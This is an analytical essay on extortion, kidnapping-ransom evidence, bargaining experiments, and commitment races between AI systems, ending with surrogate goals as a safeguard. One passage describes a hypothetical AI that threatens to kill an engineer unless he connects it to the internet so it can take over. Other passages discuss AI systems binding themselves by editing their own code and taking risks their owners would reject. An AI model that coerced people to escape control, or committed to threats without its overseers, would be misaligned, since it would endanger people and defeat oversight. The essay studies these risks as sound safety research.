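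AI could strengthen the victims too, by helping them commit to joint retaliation. Suppose Bob's $10,000 belonged to ten people with $1,000 each. If they can't coordinate, Alice can threaten them one at a time. If all ten are bound to retaliate for an attack on any of them, she risks retaliation from the whole group for at most $1,000 from each person she threatens. Most parties should want such an arrangement as long as they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them. However, each would prefer to leave the burden to the others, and a power so far ahead that it expects only to make threats has no reason to join.

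### Threats between people with different values

Extortion is also a problem for the hopeful idea that, in the long run, people with different values could trade until each group has most of what it wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of a majority with fairly conventional ideas of a good society and a minority who want as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it is. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had every other galaxy within reach, both would get a future close to the best they could imagine. Superintelligent AI might help by making contracts between such groups unbreakable.

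Unbreakable contracts would also make threats stronger. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She commits to mistreating huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he pays, he has less to spend on what he values. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Because Alice has no use for the suffering itself, she can threaten whatever Bob finds worst.

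Carrying out even a few threats could do a lot of damage. Suppose that, by Bob's values, a unit of resources does 99 times as much harm when spent on what he finds worst as it does good when spent on what he finds best. If executed threats used up 1% of all resources, the harm would cancel the good from spending the other 99% on what he finds best.

How bad executed threats would be overall depends on which moral view is correct. Some views put a limit on how good the world can be and let extra good make up for harm. If harms don't count for much more than benefits on such a view, a civilisation with vast resources could suffer some executed threats and still come close to the limit. Other views score good and bad separately, so once the good has reached its limit, further benefits can't offset any more of the bad. If the bad has a limit of the same size, a large civilisation would probably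 reach both limits and end up with a total of zero. If the bad has no limit, the total could be far below zero.

Threats might matter even if nobody ever carried one out, because people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to those with fewer scruples. It is also unclear whether everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

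Forethought does not estimate how many threats would be carried out, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the subject closely. Little has been published on it, partly because spreading the research might make threats more likely. In a single dispute, a threat is usually carried out only because someone has misjudged the other side, and very capable AI systems might rarely make that mistake. But Alice's case shows that an extortionist with many victims can know that half of them will refuse, carry out the threats against them, and still make a profit.

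How exposed people are to extortion also depends on how many others share their values. A threat to torture animals would upset everyone who cares about animals, and together they might be able to punish whoever made it. People with rare values have fewer such allies. Baumann suggests that they would be better protected if people objected to all extortion, whatever the threat was aimed at.

### Committing never to pay

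One reply is that victims can also bind themselves not to pay. If Alice knows that Bob cannot pay, pressing the button can only cost her money, so she should leave him alone.

Committing to refuse works if it deters nearly all threats. Suppose Alice is sure to threaten Bob if he is known to pay, and paying costs him $1,000. If he has bound himself to refuse, he loses $10,000 each time someone threatens him anyway, so he is better off refusing only if the policy prevents more than 90% of threats. If the button destroyed just $1,500, the policy would need to prevent only a little more than a third of them. A policy of never paying therefore becomes harder to justify as threats go from mild to catastrophic.

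Alice may still threaten Bob if she hasn't heard of his policy of refusing to pay or doesn't believe he will stick to it. She may also have committed to her threat before he committed to refusing, and the advantage of committing first can start a race. A machine that reliably keeps Bob's money out of his reach would overcome her disbelief if she could inspect the machine, and Bob has good reason to help her inspect it.

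Suppose a threat has arrived and Alice's machine is already running. Philosophers disagree about what Bob should do. According to causal decision theory, Bob should consider only what his act will bring about, so he should pay, because refusing now can't undo the threat. Other theories also take into account how Bob's choice is linked to Alice's prediction of it. On those theories, he may do better to be the kind of person who refuses, because Alice probably wouldn't have threatened someone like that. This reasoning is much stronger for an AI system whose code the threatener has read than for a person whose behavior the threatener has to guess.

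A machine that never gives in to extortion also has to recognise it, but the two sides may disagree about what would have happened without the threat, as the Cuban missile crisis showed. Some useful laws also resemble extortion. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency threatens them with harm unless they do something a selfish person would not do by default. If B's system refused every demand backed by a penalty, it would ignore court orders and legitimate sanctions for breaking a treaty. If it used a narrower definition of extortion, A would try to word its threats to fall outside it.

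### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

The most direct evidence on refusing to pay comes from kidnapping. According to Baumann, all the major Western powers signed a G8 pledge not to pay ransoms, but only the United States and Britain have kept it.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether this made a difference. They divided countries into three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. They used a statistical model to find dates when the rate of kidnapping changed. Depending on the group, concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013.

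If concessions raise kidnappings by 64% to 87%, refusing to pay prevents 39% to 47% of the kidnappings that would otherwise happen. That is a large effect, but well short of the 90% that Bob needed. A government's calculation differs from Bob's because a ransom can also fund further attacks.

The policies also differed less in practice than on paper. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reports from the same study that kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans between 2001 and 2013, and in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the ten paying countries. So even the paying countries made no concessions in about three quarters of cases. Between 1978 and 2000, kidnappers had won concessions in 23.1% of cases involving Americans. One possible reason is that the US government, against its own policy, secretly sold arms to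 Iran to free hostages in Lebanon.

Jenkins, who has studied hostage cases at the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, doubts that the policy deters kidnappers. Between 1970 and 2016, terrorists kidnapped Americans more often than any other foreign nationality he lists. Britons came next (149 cases), ahead of the French (143) and the Germans (108). He also cites a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages by the think tank New America, which found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage.

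These counts can't show that refusing has no effect, because they aren't adjusted for how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places. The same problem may affect the study by Brandt and colleagues. After 2001, groups linked to al-Qaeda did much of their kidnapping in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Kidnappers also often take whoever is within reach and learn their nationality later, in which case a government's policy can hardly influence the choice of victim.

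What happens to the hostages is clearer. A 2015 West Point study, summarised by Jenkins, found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages but 12% of other Western ones. For Britons the figure was 32%. According to New America, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference, but jihadists saw France in a similar way, and French hostages came home much more often.

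Some kidnappers also gain from a refusal. They may want publicity, revenge, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame the government. These kidnappers lose nothing, or even gain, by carrying out the threat, so kidnapping stays profitable for them however often their targets refuse to pay.

Jenkins thinks that catching and punishing kidnappers does more to deter them than refusing to pay. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, sometimes with help from the FBI, yet ransom kidnapping is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Similarly, if Alice expects a punishment as bad as losing $1,000 whether or not Bob pays, she makes no profit even if every victim gives in.

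When one target refuses to pay, the threat can also move to another. When the Argentine government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. The guerrillas' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By contrast, the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in Uruguay, had to rob about 30 banks to raise $1 million.

### Laws that stop victims from paying

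A government can go further and stop families from paying. In 1991 Italy passed a law that restricted kidnap insurance and required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the immediate family. Families no longer had to resist the pressure themselves, since they had lost access to the money.

Kidnapping almost disappeared in Italy, but the law doesn't account for most of the decline. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, counted 688 kidnappings for ransom between 1968 and 2012. There were about 46 a year from 1974 to 1984 but only about 10 a year over the next decade, and most of that decade came before the law. They attribute the decline partly to the law and the growing attraction of the drugs trade, but give more weight to political pressure and the conduct of the police.

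Another difficulty with paying is that the extortionist may demand more, as one of their cases shows. In January 1988 members of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, kidnapped Cesare Casella in Pavia. His family paid a billion lire that August, and the kidnappers called it a first instalment. A magistrate then froze the family's bank accounts, which the law allowed but did not yet require. Casella escaped in January 1990. Schelling observed that a threat works only alongside a promise to hold back if the victim complies, and these kidnappers could not make that promise believable. A reliable AI device could make it believable, which would give victims more reason to pay.

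The law may have changed how kidnappers worked. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) covers 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010, excluding those in which the hostage died. After 1991 the cases split into very short ones, in which the kidnappers took what they could before anyone froze the accounts, and very long ones, which lasted about 200 days on average. The long ones probably lasted because families had to raise money secretly through friends. Only about 13% of the cases came after the law, so the pattern rests on few observations. Data on kidnappings that took place also cannot show how many the law prevented.

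Jenkins thinks the bans in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect, and warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground and turn desperate families into criminals. Harsher punishment can also backfire. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that hostage deaths in Italy became more common after the penalty for kidnapping rose, since killing the hostage now added less to the sentence. The trend reversed when Italy also raised the penalty for murder. An agreement to punish AI-enabled extortion should likewise leave the threatener a good reason not to carry out the threat.

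Some governments have tried similar bans against ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money for the key. North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying. Such a ban is easier to enforce against a city council than against a frightened family, because the council has auditors and public accounts. But gangs that attack any poorly protected network may not know which victims are forbidden to pay. And if private companies can still pay, the gangs may target them instead, as the guerrillas did in Argentina.

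### Extortion in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers control what each side can do. Most use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the extortion is less obvious than an explicit ransom demand. Press and Dyson had proved that a player can use a simple rule to claim a fixed, larger share of the gains from cooperation. The rule rewards cooperation just enough that the other player earns most by always cooperating, even though the extortioner doesn't always cooperate in return.

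*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this on 60 biology students in Germany. Each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent it was. The harsher of two extortionate programs defected in the first round and after any round in which the student defected. After a round in which the student cooperated, it cooperated 69% or 54% of the time, depending on its own last move. In the long run, for every three cents this program earns above what it would get if both players always defected, the student earns only one cent above that amount. Two generous programs gave students about the same incentive to cooperate but let them earn at least as much as the program.

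The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but less than the generous programs did.

| Program | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 |

Students cooperated in only 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 68% against the generous ones. Against the harsher program, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that they had cared about equality. Slow learning may also have contributed, but it doesn't explain why they cooperated so much more often with the generous programs, which were just as complicated.

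Resistance does not always defeat extortion, as *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports. Other experiments suggest that extortion's success depends on the game. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, meaning that the victim can't do better by resisting. In other games, cooperation breaks down.

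Unequal power helps the extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners, and 13 of the 29 stronger players in one version of the game behaved extortionately. They earned 27.1 cents on average, while the other stronger players earned 22.1. The extortionate players' partners got 16.1 cents, instead of the 22.1 they would have received from a player who wasn't extortionate.

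Rewards for beating the other side can also sustain extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones, and came out ahead only after a €10 bonus. They did not become more cooperative even though their partners kept punishing them. Military rivals often have a similar incentive, because each cares about being stronger than the other as well as about its own wealth.

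People may also prefer to be represented by an extortioner. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a game in which groups had to reach a shared target. Voters tended to choose representatives who got the other groups to contribute more while their own group contributed less. A government choosing how its AI negotiator should behave might be tempted to have it extort others in the same way.

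### One-off threats between great powers or AI systems

Great powers will often face extortion under different conditions from students and hostage negotiators. A student who resists an extortioner loses a few cents and can hope for better treatment in later rounds. If B refuses A's demand for the province, it may lose its power grid, and there may be no later round. Suppose B loses fifty times as much by refusing as by giving in. A commitment never to give in is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than 98% of threats, and nothing in the kidnapping data comes close to that. Punishing kidnappers even after they were paid seems to have worked best against kidnapping, but there is no police force above A and B to do the same. The nearest substitute is retaliation by B and its allies, which could start the kind of conflict that B wanted to avoid.

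On the other hand, B could prove its resolve much better than any government has to kidnappers. Kidnappers know little about what a foreign cabinet will do, and cabinets have secretly broken their word. If A could inspect the system that controls B's response and see that it will never hand over the province, A would know before making a threat that the threat would fail. Deterrence might then come much closer to 98%, as long as A had not already committed itself.

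AI systems may also lack the stubbornness that protected the students. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, a player who cared only about money should have cooperated in every round and let the extortioner take the larger share. An AI negotiator trained only to get the best payoff for its owner might do the same. Its designers could make it willing to punish unfair treatment even when that lowers the payoff, but they would have to decide how much to risk when a power grid is at stake rather than a few cents.

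An AI system might also make a threat on its own behalf. In a speculative example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an AI system needs internet access to take over the world and tells an engineer to connect it. It says that if he refuses, it will look for another way to take over and then kill him. He has no reputation to protect and no second chance. But once the system had taken over, it would gain nothing by killing him, so unless it has a commitment device, he has some reason to doubt the threat. If his team has prepared for this, he can also threaten to shut the system down. This counterthreat may fail, because the system could argue that someone will later run another version of it, which would carry out the original threat.

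## Why rivals may race to commit first

Bob's promise never to pay protects him only if Alice learns of it before she has bound herself to her threat. Each of them therefore gains by committing first. This is called a commitment race, or an extortion race when the commitments are threats. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in commitment races and make disastrous commitments as a result.

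### Bullies and cowards

The argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, a narrower use of the word than usual because these agents ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent would buy bread from a baker who had burned down all the other bakeries if his bread was now the cheapest.

A consequentialist agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, because once a threat has been made, giving in leads to a better outcome than resisting. In Kokotajlo's words, consequentialists are both "bullies" and "cowards". Concern for reputation usually restrains both habits. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if that would invite much more bullying later. But this restraint may fail when the stakes are very high or when reputation matters little.

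When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other, because the other treats the commitment as a fact and adapts to it. This is why the driver who throws out the steering wheel first wins the game of chicken. In the earlier province example, whichever of A and B commits first gets its way. Being first is worth 2 to either of them, even though B only wants to keep what it has. But if both commit without seeing what the other has done, A wrecks the grid for nothing, and A loses 1 while B loses 10.

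### Why early commitments are ill-informed

Committing first helps an agent only if its rival knows about the commitment when making its own choice. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Wednesday, but B doesn't hear about A's commitment until Friday, A gains nothing from having committed earlier. An agent can also learn of a commitment by reasoning. If it studies its rival closely, it may work out what the rival has committed to, and then it will give way. The safest course is therefore to commit before learning much about the rival, and perhaps before thinking much about it.

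But an agent can't choose its commitment well without knowing what its rival can do, what the rival considers fair, and what will happen if they clash. Kokotajlo compares this situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a pot or let it grow. Both would gain if both waited, but each does better by taking the pot just before the other does. Similarly, two consequentialists would benefit if both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other.

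Even defensive commitments can collide. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think briefly about commitment races, and each then binds itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

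The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both standard definitions of a reasonable deal, but they can lead to very different splits. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power. Every unit they use is worth the same to them, but B can't use more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had, which is 100 for A and 50 for B. Each gets two thirds of that maximum, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 116.7 and they fight. If the commitments were reversed, the demands would add up to only 83.3, and both could be met.

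Kokotajlo considers the objection that people rarely make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles today, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to. One of his replies is that people can't commit themselves for life at will, whereas an AI system could do so by changing its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and things could have gone very badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. AI systems may also find it easier to make threats believable, be harder to retaliate against, and care less about their reputation. He adds that people do make such threats and fight such battles, especially where there is no government to stop them.

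He described his claims as strong but vaguely stated and weakly held. He said he was not certain that the problem was big, and he did not claim that disaster was likely.

### How better devices can start a race

To see when being first matters, suppose A and B have to split 100. Each can try to commit to demanding 80, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other. If both attempts succeed, neither side can back down and both get 0. If only one succeeds, that side gets 80 and the other gets 20. If neither succeeds, they get 50 each.

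If only one side tries to commit, it expects 50 + 30q and the other expects 50 − 30q. If both try, each expects 50(1 − q²). The table shows these values for a device that works half the time and one that works 80% of the time.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Neither tries | Only one tries | Both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 each | 65 for the one that tries, 35 for the other | 37.5 each |
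| 80% | 50 each | 74 for the one that tries, 26 for the other | 18 each |

With the 50% device, A should try to commit whether or not B does. If B doesn't try, A gets an average of 65 by trying instead of 50, and if B does, A gets 37.5 instead of 35. The same is true for B, so both try. They clash a quarter of the time, which wastes an average of 25 out of the 100. Neither gains by being first, because the other will try anyway.

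With the 80% device, A still wants to try to commit if B doesn't. But if B knows that A is going to try, B does better to hold back and get 26 than to try as well and get 18. The side that first shows it is trying therefore expects 74, and the slower side expects 26. When reliability is below 60%, both sides try and waste part of the total. Above 60%, they have a reason to race, so improving commitment devices can turn mutual waste into a contest over who moves first.

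Winning the race is worth enough to justify a high risk of error. Suppose A can commit first only by hurrying, and hurrying may introduce a mistake in its terms that leaves both sides with nothing. If B will otherwise commit first, A should hurry as long as the risk of a mistake is below about 65%. At a risk of 60%, A would expect to get about 30 and B about 10, although each could have had 50 if neither had tried to commit first.

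If neither side can commit first, each has to guess what the other will do. With the 80% device, A gains by trying to commit if it thinks B is less than 75% likely to try. In the balanced outcome, each side tries three quarters of the time, they clash 36% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 32, which is less than with the 50% device.

If rivals could see whether each other's attempts had worked, they would avoid clashes but still race to commit first. Suppose A tries first with the 50% device. If A succeeds, B settles for 20. If A fails, B can safely make its own attempt. A expects 57.5 and B expects 42.5, so both would still prefer to go first.

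### Incompatible demands in economics

Economists have studied similar situations for decades, mostly with wage talks and other negotiations in mind. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gives an early model, in which two bargainers state their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each bargainer decides whether to back down and take a penalty. Each learns the size of its own penalty only after making its demand, and never learns the other's. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), the bargainers in this model may fail to agree, and if the penalty is unlikely to be very large, every equilibrium includes some chance of failure.

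The split of 100 suggests that even weak commitments aren't entirely safe. If a device works only 10% of the time, trying it gives A an average of 53 instead of 50 when B doesn't try, and 49.5 instead of 47 when B does. Both sides therefore try, and they clash 1% of the time. Weak devices make clashes rare enough that both sides find the risk worth taking.

In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a model in which bargainers can make binding commitments at a low cost. To find the possible outcomes, the two researchers repeatedly eliminated any choice that another choice always beats. If commitment attempts never fail, three outcomes remain: one side gets everything, the other side gets everything, or there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts succeed with a probability q below 1, only one outcome remains, with a q² probability of conflict. That probability is 25% if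 attempts succeed half the time and about 90% if they succeed 95% of the time. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a follow-up paper, notes that the result depends on the parties being able to commit only before they negotiate.

The result looks different from the split of 100, where an 80% device gives the slower side a reason to hold back. The size of the demand explains much of the difference. A demand for 80 leaves B with 20, which B can lose by resisting. If A demands all 100, B gets nothing when A's attempt succeeds, whether or not B has tried to commit, so B may as well try. With an 80% device and demands for everything, B expects 18 if it tries and 10 if it holds back. Both sides therefore try, and they clash 64% of the time. So highly reliable devices lead to a race if the demands leave the other side something worth having, and to frequent clashes if they don't. Once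 A has gone first with a demand for everything, B still has a reason to try unless the devices never fail.

How long a commitment lasts also affects the outcome. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that wear off at random, where a party whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The bargainers begin with incompatible offers, hold out until one commitment lapses, and then agree. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the terms are. By the same reasoning, an AI device that held a government to its demand for decades would lead to a long stand-off and an unequal settlement.

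Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that the strength of a commitment depends on what the parties have demanded. In that model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. This may describe two governments with a long history of negotiation better than two newly built AI systems.

People also seem less ruthless than the theory predicts. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, ran an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. A responder who can commit in advance to rejecting low offers has the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary game. Responders used this power, but less than predicted, and they asked for less than proposers did.

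### Refusing unfair demands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk and decision theory since the 2000s, thinks that a capable agent would not give in to a demand just because someone else had committed first. It would decide what was fair and refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose B considers 50 fair and A demands 80. If B accepts 60% of the time, A expects 48, less than the 50 it would have got by asking for a fair share. Committing earlier doesn't help A, because B's answer depends only on the size of the demand.

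When this policy fails to deter A, B expects only 12, compared with the 20 it would get by always accepting. An agent that considered only the consequences from that point on would accept. Kokotajlo's argument therefore does not apply to an agent like Yudkowsky's, and the disagreement is largely about which kind of AI system people will build.

In standard game theory, players choose the best response to what others do. An AI system could easily learn to do the same, especially if it spent most of its training on tasks with no rivals. By the time it could change how it reasons, it might already be in a race to commit first. But people have learned over many generations not to let others exploit them. AI systems may pick up similar habits from human writing or from dealing with each other, and bullying becomes less rewarding as more agents resist it.

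In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) uses the term "Fair Policy" for making fair demands and refusing unfair ones. This policy would solve the problem if virtually every agent powerful enough to bargain over high stakes followed it and they all agreed on what was fair. But he doubts they would. Even if two AI systems accept the same decision theory, they may see the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence, or have learned to bargain against different opponents.

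The Fair Policy could also work if the other side always chose the best response to it, but DiGiovanni sees no good reason to be confident of that either. B keeps its policy independent of A's because otherwise A could exploit it. A may reason the same way and commit to demanding 80, hoping most rivals will give in. If A then meets B, and B refuses 40% of the time, an average of 40 out of every 100 is lost.

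Yudkowsky has also proposed a way for agents to limit the damage when they disagree about fairness. Each side starts with the outcome it thinks is fair and works down a list of alternatives, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. In his example, the payoffs go from 100 for each side to 98 and 99, and then to 96 and 98. Unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should meet at an outcome that is somewhat wasteful but much better than a fight. Because the other side also loses at each step, neither side gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

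Getting both sides to take part in such a procedure is difficult. DiGiovanni imagines an AI system called Friendly, which has good values, and one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and it doesn't mind a fight very much. If Clippy joins, Friendly knows that the worst outcome is ruled out and may demand more than it otherwise would. Clippy therefore stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy takes part, but then it would have to prove what it would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than proving what it will do.

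### Updateless agents

Some decision theorists hoped that updateless agents would have no need to hurry. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. It doesn't need to commit beforehand, because it already does what its earlier self would have wanted to commit to.

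In a bargain, such an agent could take its time, because it could learn what its rival had done and still ignore the information wherever responding to it would have been a bad policy from the start. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some foolish commitments, assuming an agent can reason this way and show others that it does. For example, if A had committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only because it never considered the Nash solution, A could correct the oversight later.

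Two updateless agents can still clash, because they are in effect playing chicken without seeing each other's moves. Suppose commitments in the split of 100 never fail, and A and B each initially put the chance that the other will demand 80 at 50%. Demanding 80 then has an expected value of 0.5 × 80 = 40, while holding back has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35. Both follow the policy that looked best at the start, and both get 0. If each had initially put the chance at 70%, both would have held back and got 50. Whether they clash depends on their initial beliefs, and nothing guarantees that these will lead to compatible demands.

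An agent can't avoid this problem by looking at everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the rival has done, the rival can exploit it, and otherwise the agent is still relying on its initial beliefs. Adapting more to a rival helps an agent avoid a clash but also makes it easier to exploit.

Yudkowsky objects that this misdescribes updateless agents, which have no reason to fear information. That is fair, but an updateless agent still has to decide how much its actions should depend on what it learns, and the beliefs it uses to decide may be badly wrong about a rival it has never met. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless for the rest of his life soon after hearing of the idea, and later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself at the time.

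### Thinking first and looking later

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, gives a more confident answer. It argues that the time pressure is an illusion. On this view, an agent can think for as long as it likes without losing its advantage, until it learns what the other side has committed to or its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate. The post therefore recommends that both sides choose their commitments carefully before studying each other.

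According to the post, well-informed agents can be expected to choose demands that nearly fit together, and it proposes graded punishments for small overlaps. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything above 49% that the other takes, plus a further 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each, and the first rule reduces this to 49%. Both are now 2% short, so each destroys another 1% of the pie from the other's share. The process settles at 47% each, so an overlap of 2% destroys 6% of the pie. Without the extra punishment, a side could demand 70% at no risk to itself, hoping to meet someone who asked for only 30%.

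This scheme works only if both sides already nearly agree on what is fair. If each side demanded 60% and applied the same rule, each would get 20%, and if each demanded two thirds, they would destroy the whole pie.

The post's author soon became less confident. In a first correction, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it. A few days later the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its policy, under which it gives in to rivals that made their demands rigid before they could know about the exception. If agents commonly make such exceptions, committing blindly to a large demand becomes advantageous again and the race resumes, even though each exception seems harmless because it can't encourage a rival that doesn't know about it. The author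 now claims only that graded punishment can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

The post is mainly about agents in distant parts of the universe that bargain by simulating each other. Those agents can put off learning about each other, but rival governments can't. Their intelligence services exist to discover what the other side is doing, and a treaty may require the governments to inspect each other's AI systems. A government that deliberately avoided learning about its rival's commitments would also risk missing preparations for an attack.

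### Whether to leave the problem to future AI

AI systems far better than people at strategy may find a solution when they need one, but DiGiovanni thinks the usual arguments for being confident of this are weak. He does expect smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part. Aggressive demands are risky because fewer agents will accept them than will accept a fair split.

Conflict is wasteful, but that doesn't guarantee that capable agents will avoid it, because a demand can be worth the risk when an agent makes it, even if both sides regret it later. AI systems that are very good at cooperation may still fail to reach a deal. Programs that read each other's code may solve the prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer the same alternative and need only a way to hold each other to it. In a bargain, each side prefers a different deal, and the obstacle is the other side, which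 may be getting more capable at the same rate. Greater capability may not help in that case, just as a Go program that gets better at beating humans finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself.

An AI system could gain enough power to take part in a high-stakes bargain before it becomes an excellent bargainer. It might be superb at engineering, for example, and still handle its first serious dispute badly. Proving to a rival that a commitment is genuine may take long preparation, so a system that discovers the right policy in the middle of a crisis may be too late to convince anyone. People could also commit too early themselves, by building a rigid bargaining policy into an early system whose successors inherit it.

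Even an AI system that faithfully pursues its owner's goals could take risks that the owner would reject, because there is no agreed standard for how to decide in these cases. Developers could reduce this danger by instructing their systems not to make such commitments without consulting people, but those people would need to understand the problem well enough to answer sensibly.

Another option is to leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable systems and work now on making clashes less harmful. The best-known proposals are safe Pareto improvements, which change how parties interact so that none of them ends up worse off, however the original interaction would have gone. DiGiovanni considers them the closest thing to a general solution that he knows of, but he doesn't think they are certain to work.

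## Surrogate goals and other ways to make threats less harmful

A surrogate goal gives a possible victim something harmless to care about, so that threateners target that instead of what really matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year. The Center is a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

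### Giving Alice something worthless to threaten

Suppose Bob leaves his $10,000 with an AI agent, which decides whether to pay when Alice demands $1,000. He also gives the agent a digital token that nobody would buy, and designs the agent to respond to a threat against the token exactly as it would to a threat against the money. As before, destroying the money costs Alice $500, while destroying the token costs her $490. The agent gives in to 40% of threats and treats the rest as bluffs, but Alice's machine carries out every threat the agent refuses.

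| | Alice threatens the money | Alice threatens the token |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays (40%)** | Alice +1,000, Bob −1,000 | Alice +1,000, Bob −1,000 |
| **Agent refuses (60%)** | Alice −500, Bob −10,000 | Alice −490, Bob 0 |
| **Average** | Alice +100, Bob −6,400 | Alice +106, Bob −400 |

Alice does slightly better by threatening the token, so she switches. Bob still loses $1,000 whenever the agent pays, but he no longer loses anything when it refuses.

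Bob needs an agent for this because he can't just decide to care about a token. He also has to give up the power to overrule the agent. Once Alice has threatened the token, he would like the agent to refuse her demand, since he has nothing to lose. If she expects him to overrule the agent, she will go back to threatening the money.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out two advantages of surrogate goals over other defences. A commitment never to pay makes Alice worse off, so she has a reason to fight it, whereas a surrogate goal leaves her no worse off. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong his bargaining position is. If he offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to guess how much she could otherwise get out of him.

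### How the scheme can fail

Alice will switch only if threatening the token is at least as good for her as threatening the money. Suppose Bob had the agent refuse token threats a little more often, because nothing real is at stake. If it refused 70% of them, Alice would lose an average of $43 by threatening the token, so she would threaten the money instead and the token would no longer protect Bob.

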